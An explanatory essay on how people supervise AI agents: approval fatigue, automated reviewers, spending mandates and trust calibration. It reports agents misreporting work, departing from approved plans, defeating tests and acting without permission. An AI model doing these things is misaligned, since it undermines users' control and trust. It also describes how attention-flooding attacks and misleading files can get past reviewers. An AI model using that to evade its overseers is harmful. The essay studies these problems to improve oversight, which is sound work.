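Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible change to local files, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with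 manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the system flags as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if auto-mode sessions ran longer and gave the system more to flag. The bias could also favor manual mode. Determining which mode is safer would require the total number of sessions in each, including unflagged ones.

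The users also chose their own mode. People who work on live databases may keep manual approval because their work is risky, and they would have more serious accidents with any kind of review. The comparison would also make auto mode look safer than it is if the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but on its own it would not show that auto mode prevents harm.

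*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on how reviewers change over time. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviewing period, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews.

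Approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so a general drift towards leniency doesn't explain the rise in approvals of the agents' code. The agents' submissions didn't get smaller either. The agents may have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They consider habituation the likelier explanation because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also draw fewer comments, since reviewers mostly comment when they object to something. The median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue was growing.

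Even the later approval rate is far below the 97% for permission prompts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because these reviewers could read the actual changes and could comment without approving or rejecting them. Still, people evidently don't approve everything an agent produces.

### When asking more often makes things worse

If attention runs out, a firm can make its agent less safe by having it ask more questions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. A program gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person, who gets less reliable as requests accumulate. After ℓ requests, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

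r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the person is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. Dangerous actions run unchecked if the program sends too few to the person, but if it sends too many, harmless requests take up the attention that dangerous ones need.

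| Requests before tiring (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if it sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the program sent 88% of routine actions to the person, 50 harmless actions were enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

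Turan acknowledges that the shape of these results follows from his assumption that people tire in this way, which he did not test on people. His simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% when fresh. Still, the simulation shows that an extra request can make the answers to later requests worse, as well as taking time. A firm that adds approvals after every incident may therefore be weakening the approvals it already has.

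Sending only the risky actions for human approval also requires agreement about which ones are risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with compliance. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but Ruth and her finance director could easily differ in the same way about a non-refundable room.

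### The case for strengthening oversight

Poor results from human approval can be a reason to improve it rather than remove it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people supervise agents badly because of how companies design and deploy the agents, and that companies should redesign them around what supervisors need. Users of current agents have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces more text than they can follow. If testers miss 86% of dangerous commands in an interface that shows them a stream of technical text, the interface may be the cause.

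Mitchell and colleagues add that people who only supervise a machine get worse at supervising it, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. Someone who has approved hotel bookings for two years without making one may no longer know which part of Lisbon the client is in.

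Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on her approvals could favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries. Those summaries would make it even easier to approve without thinking. They present this as a risk and have not shown it happening in a deployed agent.

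Some of the proposed remedies are for the companies that build agents. An agent could have the user record her own choice before it shows its recommendation, which would counter anchoring. At high-stakes moments, it could ask what assumption her approval rests on. It could also group related actions for her to review together, and leave checks that need no judgement to software.

Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could make sure that the person who approves an action does not gain if it goes ahead, and drop output targets that penalize careful reading. They could also cheaply test their reviewers by planting known errors among the requests, much as Anthropic's experiment did. This would also make errors less rare, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking.

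Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from earlier research on automation and on how people use computers and added a few of their own. They did not test the full set on people supervising agents, so it's unclear how much it would raise a catch rate of 13.6%. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company competing for users therefore has a reason to leave such designs out.

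They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than habits can. Yu and colleagues' reviewers did adapt, by approving more and commenting less. Nobody measured the quality of the code, which would help show whether this was good judgement or habituation.

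Friction also takes time, so it is practical only if a firm has few decision points. If Ruth spent two minutes recording her own choice before each request, 300 requests a month would take her ten hours, while five would take ten minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. To that extent they agree with the second premise, at least about frequent, technical, one-step approvals, where the evidence for it is strongest. They would use the time saved to improve the remaining approvals.

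Anthropic advises people to keep only the high-stakes reviews for themselves, but if Mitchell and colleagues are right, someone who stops reviewing ordinary actions will gradually get worse at reviewing the important ones. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this, because it measured people within single sessions and the loss of skill would take months. To be safe either way, a firm could have Ruth book an occasional trip by hand, though this would take up an afternoon that the agent would have saved her.

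## Deciding in advance: rules, limits and automated reviewers

The argument's third premise is that something else can settle routine decisions at least as well as the person would. Instead of making each decision herself, Ruth can write a standing rule or set a spending limit before the agent starts. She can also approve one plan for the whole job, let an automated reviewer judge each action, or let the agent act as long as she can undo the result.

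### Standing rules

An "allow" or "never" rule takes effect without anyone's attention, but Ruth writes it before she has seen the cases it will cover.

Some people allow too much with such rules, and others decide too little in advance. Programmers who use Claude Code can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one by June 2026. It counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% who allowed programs such as Python. Python will run whatever code the agent writes, so a rule that allows it allows almost everything, which is probably more than the programmers intended. By contrast, the participants in Yan's study wrote their rules before they had seen any requests, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later.

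Narrower rules might avoid both mistakes. Yan suggests software could look for patterns in a user's answers and propose a rule for the user to confirm. If Ruth keeps approving messages to Owen, the agent could offer to send those without asking and still ask about new recipients.

Software could also predict the answers without any rule. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an agent should be able to share in various situations, then built a system to predict their choices. Its predictions matched their choices 85.1% of the time overall, 66.9% when it had no data on the person's earlier choices, and 94.4% when it answered only if its confidence was high. But the study also found that people often grant too much access or too little, and a system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat those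 mistakes.

Any rule also needs a way to recognise the actions it covers. Yan had a language model read descriptions of software tools and label what each could do, such as spending money or deleting files. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the model missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. A numerical limit avoids this problem because any program can check whether £160 is more than £150.

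### Spending limits and signed mandates

Payment systems can enforce numerical limits outside the agent. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* (2026) describes a Mastercard product that lets a firm limit what its agents buy and how much they spend, and enforces those limits at the point of payment. An agent that misunderstands its instructions still can't exceed the limits. The firm needs to cap the total as well as each purchase, since a cap of £150 a night wouldn't stop an agent from booking 40 rooms.

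A *payment mandate* combines such limits with proof that the user agreed to them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for these mandates. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, in April 2026. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how a purchase works when the user is away. Suppose Ruth wants three rooms in Lisbon, at either of two hotels, for no more than £1,000 in total.

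1. **Drafting.** The agent turns her request into two draft mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable hotels and rooms, and the payment mandate lists the spending limits. Both are "open", which means that they contain conditions but no particular purchase.
2. **Signing.** A separate screen, called a trusted surface, shows Ruth the drafts. She confirms her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs the mandates with a cryptographic key. The mandates name the agent's own key, so no other agent can use them. Ruth can now leave.
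3. **Shopping.** The agent chooses the rooms, and the hotel signs a record of the order and its price.
4. **Closing.** The agent writes and signs two "closed" mandates for that exact order. A code computed from the order ties them to it, so nobody can substitute a different purchase.
5. **Releasing the money.** The company that holds Ruth's card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a credential for this purchase.
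6. **Charging.** The hotel checks the order against her conditions and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order.
7. **Receipts.** The hotel and the processor return signed receipts.

If the hotel or the card company can't resolve one of the conditions, it can send an error that requires Ruth to return and approve the final order herself. The mandates and receipts also serve as evidence if someone disputes who should pay for a mistake.

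AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the trusted surface and make the checks. It also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A mandate is therefore at least as reliable as Ruth would be at enforcing the £1,000 limit.

Like any limit, a mandate protects Ruth only against what its conditions describe. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists conditions for the amount, the total budget, how often the agent may buy, the sellers, the items and the date of payment. The date condition controls when the money moves, not which nights the travellers stay. A booking for the wrong week could therefore meet every condition, unless the hotel's item code specified the nights or someone added a new type of condition, which AP2 permits. The agent also drafts the mandates, so if it puts in the wrong week and Ruth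 signs without noticing, the later checks will all pass.

Some wishes are too subjective for a mandate. Ruth can sign a request for a really nice hotel, but code can't check whether she got one. American Express plans to protect cardholders against certain errors by agents, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) notes that claims may fail if the customer's wish was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice".

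Much of this is still at the trial stage. The consumer purchase that Mastercard and Antom demonstrated was a cup of coffee, and the American Express system for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations in October 2026.

### Approving a plan and undoing a result

With an open mandate, as with an approved plan, Ruth reads one summary, agrees once and leaves. Payment companies check the purchase against the mandate, but an agent with an ordinary approved plan to book a refundable room can still book a non-refundable one unless a program compares its actions with the plan.

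An undo period lets an action go ahead unless someone objects. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo afterwards. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic similarly lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without review, because programmers keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes.

Undoing a mistake works only if someone notices it in time. A hotel booking that Ruth can cancel until two days before arrival gives her weeks to spot the wrong dates, but that doesn't help if she doesn't read the confirmation. A one-minute delay before an email goes to the client might be long enough to notice the wrong recipient, but probably not to discover that Piotr can't travel that week.

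### How an automated reviewer works

Auto mode handles each proposed action in a fixed order.

1. **Rules.** Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. The user's own rules also apply, except for "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Auto mode sets those aside.
2. **Project files.** Edits inside the project folder go ahead.
3. **Classifier.** A language model judges everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it considers the case again and reasons through it before deciding.
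4. **Block or question.** The agent receives the reason for a block and usually looks for a safer method, or asks the user for permission.
5. **Return to manual approval.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions herself. If the agent is running where it has no way to ask anyone, the job stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed the material the agent had read because an attacker might have planted instructions in it. As a result, the classifier lacks some useful evidence. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

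The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more overreach through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. With both stages, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are overreach. The quick check would stop about nine of the ten, along with some 850 harmless actions. The full process would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless ones.

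Even then, five out of six blocks would be mistakes. This is why auto mode sends a block back to the agent, which usually only has to try again after a false alarm. If every block went to the user, approval fatigue would return. The limit of 20 blocks also makes sense, because at this rate an agent would need about 5,000 ordinary actions to reach it through false alarms alone. An agent that reaches it in 200 is probably trying something it shouldn't.

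Some prohibitions should hold even if the user asks for an exception. For example, the classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer can open files in the project, which helps when an agent proposes to run a script whose name doesn't indicate what it contains. But a file could contain text meant to mislead the reviewer. The reviewer's decisions can also vary on the same case, unlike those of a spending limit. In testing, Cursor's developers sometimes saw it allow a case six times and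 block it four times, which they took as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans. The safety figures it had published came from Claude Code. In an app that handles email or shopping, whether the user wanted an action often matters more than whether the action is dangerous.

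### Yan's comparison of three methods

Yan tested three methods on everyday tasks of this kind. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

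One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
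|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People's own rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, the group using them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked about 15 points less than the group with the reviewer, but that gap was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either, although the time spent setting them up would matter less over a longer period.

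The rules let little of the overreach through. The 35 people in this group faced 245 instances of overreach between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Every private-information request in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate ones, yet only 10 of the 35 chose it.

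It is unclear why this group approved so much. The strictest people had chosen "never" and so didn't see some requests, which would raise the approval rate among those who did. That can't fully explain the result, because even if everyone who wasn't asked would have refused, the group would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

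The automated reviewer's 53.9% result depends on the participants' decisions as well as its own. The reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

This looks like the reverse of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, where the reviewer had the final say and did far better than people. The results differ largely because the studies counted different things as errors. Anthropic's testers saw a command that almost anyone would want to stop. Yan counted an action as overreach if the user had not asked for it, but people can welcome things they didn't ask for. In the group with the reviewer, 84% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, 50% approved the insurance, and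 30% approved a public post announcing the trip. Some of these approvals were probably lapses, but others may have been sensible.

Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should do various things on its own. In the group with rules, 17 of the 35 people later approved at least one action for which they had answered "never". Their answers don't show whether they changed their minds when they saw the details or weren't paying attention.

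The groups were small, and nobody's money or privacy was at stake. Yan also recruited some people later and put them all in the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random. Among the 94 people recruited before that, the gap between setting rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had set rules. The four broad categories may also have pushed people towards "ask", since three of them mixed necessary actions with overreach. The reviewer's perfect record covers just seven actions, each judged once before the study began.

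So the third premise holds for fixed limits and, on Anthropic's evidence, for plainly dangerous commands. Among actions that are harmless but may be unwanted, a reviewer can identify the doubtful ones, but only the user knows which of them she wants.

### Matching the method to the task

Tomašev and colleagues describe characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Four matter most here.

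- **Criticality** is how important the task is and how serious a failure would be.
- **Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects. A draft email is reversible, and a sent one is not.
- **Verifiability** is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research takes expensive human effort to assess.
- **Subjectivity** is how far success depends on preference. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, which needs repeated feedback from a person.

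Ruth's trip shows why one setting for the whole job is a poor idea.

| Decision | Main difficulty | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | An error spoils everything else, but calendars make it easy to check | Automatic check, then one confirmation before any payment |
| Flights | Often non-refundable, and partly a matter of taste | Standing rule on price and departure time |
| Refundable hotel | Partly a matter of taste, but easy to undo | Book it, notify Ruth and allow her to cancel |
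| Payment | Hard to reverse, but easy to check | Signed mandate with a total limit |
| Invitation to the client | Impossible to unsend, and the right tone is a matter of judgement | Ask Ruth |

Tomašev and colleagues add that when a request is permitted but ambiguous, an agent should check with whoever made it or ask a person to confirm. A fixed list of categories can't identify such requests, because the ambiguity may come from an email that arrived that morning.

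### When a question is worth asking

A simple calculation can guide the choice between asking and going ahead. Asking is worthwhile if

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, d is the chance that the person catches the error, and c is the cost of asking.

If a payment has a one in 1,000 chance of a $5,000 mistake, the expected loss is $5. Asking a person to check it takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.33 if their time costs $40 an hour. If they catch 17% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, the check saves an expected $0.85, so the agent should ask. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught 5%, and at that rate the check saves $0.25, less than it costs. The check breaks even at a catch rate of 6.6%.

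We can use the same figures to estimate how much a needless question weakens later ones. Suppose the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 questions. Each question then lowers it by 0.24 percentage points, which reduces the value of every later question about a payment like this one by 1.2 cents. If 50 of those are still to come, a needless question reduces their total value by $0.60, on top of the $0.33.

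An automated reviewer lowers p. If it stops 83% of the errors, the chance that a mistaken payment reaches the person falls to 0.00017, and asking her is worth only $0.14 even when she isn't tired. The possible loss would have to exceed about $11,400 for asking her to be worthwhile. The threshold is higher if people tend to miss the same errors as the reviewer, as Anthropic's testers did.

Criticality and irreversibility both raise L. Verifiability makes errors easier for both software and people to catch. When a decision is subjective, the agent is more likely to be wrong, but the user is also more likely to notice because she knows what she likes. Suppose the agent's invitation has a one in 20 chance of irritating the client, at a cost of $50 in goodwill, and Ruth would spot the problem 80% of the time. Asking her is then worth $2, which is more than it is worth to ask a fresh reviewer about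 the $5,000 payment.

The formula gives ten losses of $500 the same weight as one of $5,000. A firm that could not survive the larger loss should set a hard limit, whatever the result of the calculation. The formula also needs realistic numbers. Ruth can read L off an invoice and work out c from her salary, but she can estimate p and d only if someone records how often the agent makes mistakes and how often she catches them.

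## When people trust an agent enough to delegate

The argument's fourth premise is that people can tell which decisions an agent would make at least as well as they would. The premise fails if they trust agents too much, too little, or equally on every task.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An agent's *trustworthiness* is how well it does a task in its principal's interest. *Trust* is the principal's attitude towards the agent, and *reliance* is her behaviour, such as letting it make a booking. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

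How much people rely on an agent therefore does not always match how much they trust it. Ruth may trust an agent but book the hotel herself because giving it instructions would take longer. She may also rely on an agent she doubts because her train leaves in ten minutes.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Ruth would trust her agent too much if she let it write to the client because it had made a dozen good hotel bookings, and too little if she went back to comparing fares by hand after one booking for the wrong week.

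A person's trust in an agent can be right on average but wrong for every task. If the agent finds the best fare 99% of the time and gets the tone of an invitation right 60% of the time, someone who expects it to succeed 80% of the time at everything will check too many fares and too few invitations. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call *functional specificity*, meaning that it doesn't vary with the function. Trust should also change when the agent does. If its maker replaces the underlying language model in June, Ruth's experience in May is only partly relevant.

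People who are inclined to trust automation don't necessarily trust it too much. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while the others noticed 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but say this needs more research.

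### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See group the information that supports trust into three categories. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably it has worked so far. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether their aims fit the user's.

For Ruth, 20 trips with the right dates are evidence of performance. If she also knows that the agent checks the dates against the client's email before it pays, she has evidence of its process and a reason to expect the next trip to go well even if the dates are unusual. Evidence of purpose would include how the agent's maker earns money.

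People can infer one kind of information about an agent from another, such as its purpose from its performance, but some of these inferences are unsafe. Twenty correct bookings are no evidence that an agent doesn't favor a hotel chain that pays commission. Many of Lee and See's examples are autopilots and factory controllers, whose designers mostly wanted what the operators wanted. The maker of a free shopping assistant may have other customers to please, so the assistant's good performance is weaker evidence of good purpose.

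### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

Some of the best-known experiments on trust in automation concern forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's predictions and a human's. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They predicted how real past students had ranked against their classmates on a measure of success, using eight facts about each student. The model used the same facts.

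The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's results for 15 students, one made 15 predictions and saw their own results, one did both, and one did neither. Each person then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at $1 for every prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Choosing the model's predictions was worth $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for human predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. The pattern held when the alternative was another participant's predictions, and in a task about airline passengers where people's errors were nearly twice the model's.

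Participants' confidence ratings suggest why. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, even though those mistakes were larger than the model's. People who saw both sets of results were about equally confident in themselves and the model, and most then chose themselves.

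This reluctance is called *algorithm aversion*, a term writers often apply too broadly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that others have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Most participants in the 2015 studies who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it. On this evidence, Ruth might trust her agent readily at first, then trust it less than it deserves after she first sees it make a mistake, while mistakes she never sees would not change her trust.

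Later work offers another explanation for the preference. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people accepted a greater risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. An increase in error seems to bother people less when the error is already large. Suppose an agent always pays £20 more than the lowest fare, while Ruth finds the lowest fare half the time and overpays by £50 otherwise. She overpays by £25 on average, so the agent is cheaper. But if her annoyance grows with the square root of the overpayment, it is about 4.5 on every trip the agent books and averages about 3.5 on the trips she books, so she would keep booking flights herself even if she had no dislike of machines.

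### The effect of a small amount of control

In the 2015 studies, people had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants change the predictions. They asked 288 people to predict 20 school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it, compared with 73% of those who could freely change 10 of the 20 predictions and 76% of those who could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

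A second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted change.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Moving every prediction two percentiles in the right direction would only reduce the model's error from 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5. People who could make small changes still earned more than people who could make none, because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model, and were more likely to use it again after learning their results.

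So a little control makes people more willing to accept an imperfect system, and in these experiments they benefited because the system performed better than they did. But almost as many people accepted the system with two percentiles of control as with ten, so offering control can raise acceptance without improving the system much. A company with a poor agent might gain users this way. Similarly, Yan's participants felt about as much in control when their own rules gave them weaker protection.

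A full override lets Ruth replace the agent's choice, which gives her much more control than a two-point adjustment. She could swap the airport hotel for the one near the client. Whether that improves the trip depends on what she knows. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people's adjustments often made algorithmic forecasts worse, but Ruth knows more than the agent about where Owen and Piotr would like to stay.

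### Trust that varies from task to task

Agents act as well as make predictions, and people may object to an action even if they like the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The students used realistic but invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent after each task. The table gives their average ratings out of 5.

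| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email was the exception. The agent sent it without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students commented on this. Nobody could take the email back once it had gone to someone else. The researchers had rated the assignment as the task with the highest stakes, but there the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before doing anything with it.

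Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, which users feel when an agent's work is acceptable but they wish they had been asked to approve it before the agent acted. This can happen even when the agent follows instructions. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, although the schedule was useful.

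The evidence that the students wanted to be asked about the email is strong for so small a study, because the difference from each of the other four tasks was large and statistically significant. The evidence on trust is weaker. The gap in trust between the email and the schedule was not significant, and the email was also rated the least successful task, so part of the drop in trust may reflect the quality of the writing. All the students also did the tasks in the same order with the same agent. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of other people seeing it. Ruth's invitation to the client is irreversible and seen by someone else, while booking a non-refundable room is only irreversible.

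Still, the students trusted the agent more on some tasks than on others, as the fourth premise requires. They distinguished tasks mainly by the consequences of a mistake. In the earlier formula for when a question is worth asking, this is L, the loss if an action is wrong, and they had a good sense of it. The study did not test whether they could estimate p, the chance that the action is wrong, and a person who is right about L can still be badly wrong about p.

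### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

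Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and experienced users watch and intervene when something goes wrong. But even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while others occurred because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If the same share applies to experienced users, they correct the agent or supply missing context in about 3% of turns.

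The rise in interruptions doesn't show that people supervise more closely overall. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, which Anthropic does not count as an interruption. Once she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt the agent to stop a bad step. Interruptions could therefore rise even if she stops the agent less often overall.

The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who grew frustrated with the agent or lost files because of it may have stopped using it long before reaching that number.

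Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without sharp jumps at new model releases. If users were tracking the agent's abilities closely, their reliance should have jumped when a better model came out. Anthropic takes the lack of jumps as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It is equally a sign that reliance depends on people's habits and the kinds of work they attempt, as well as on what the agent can do.

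Showing that trust is warranted requires evidence of results as well as usage. Anthropic found that its own staff's reliance on Claude Code rose along with its performance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These staff know the product unusually well, however.

The agent can also help by flagging when it is uncertain. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is encouraging, though Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments.

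### Failures that users notice and failures they miss

Users can learn from experience only about the failures they notice. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find reports of agents handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. They sorted 6,623 such failures into 23 types in seven groups.

| Group | Share of reports | Example |
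|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports work it did not do |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals private data |
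| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a test but defeats its purpose |

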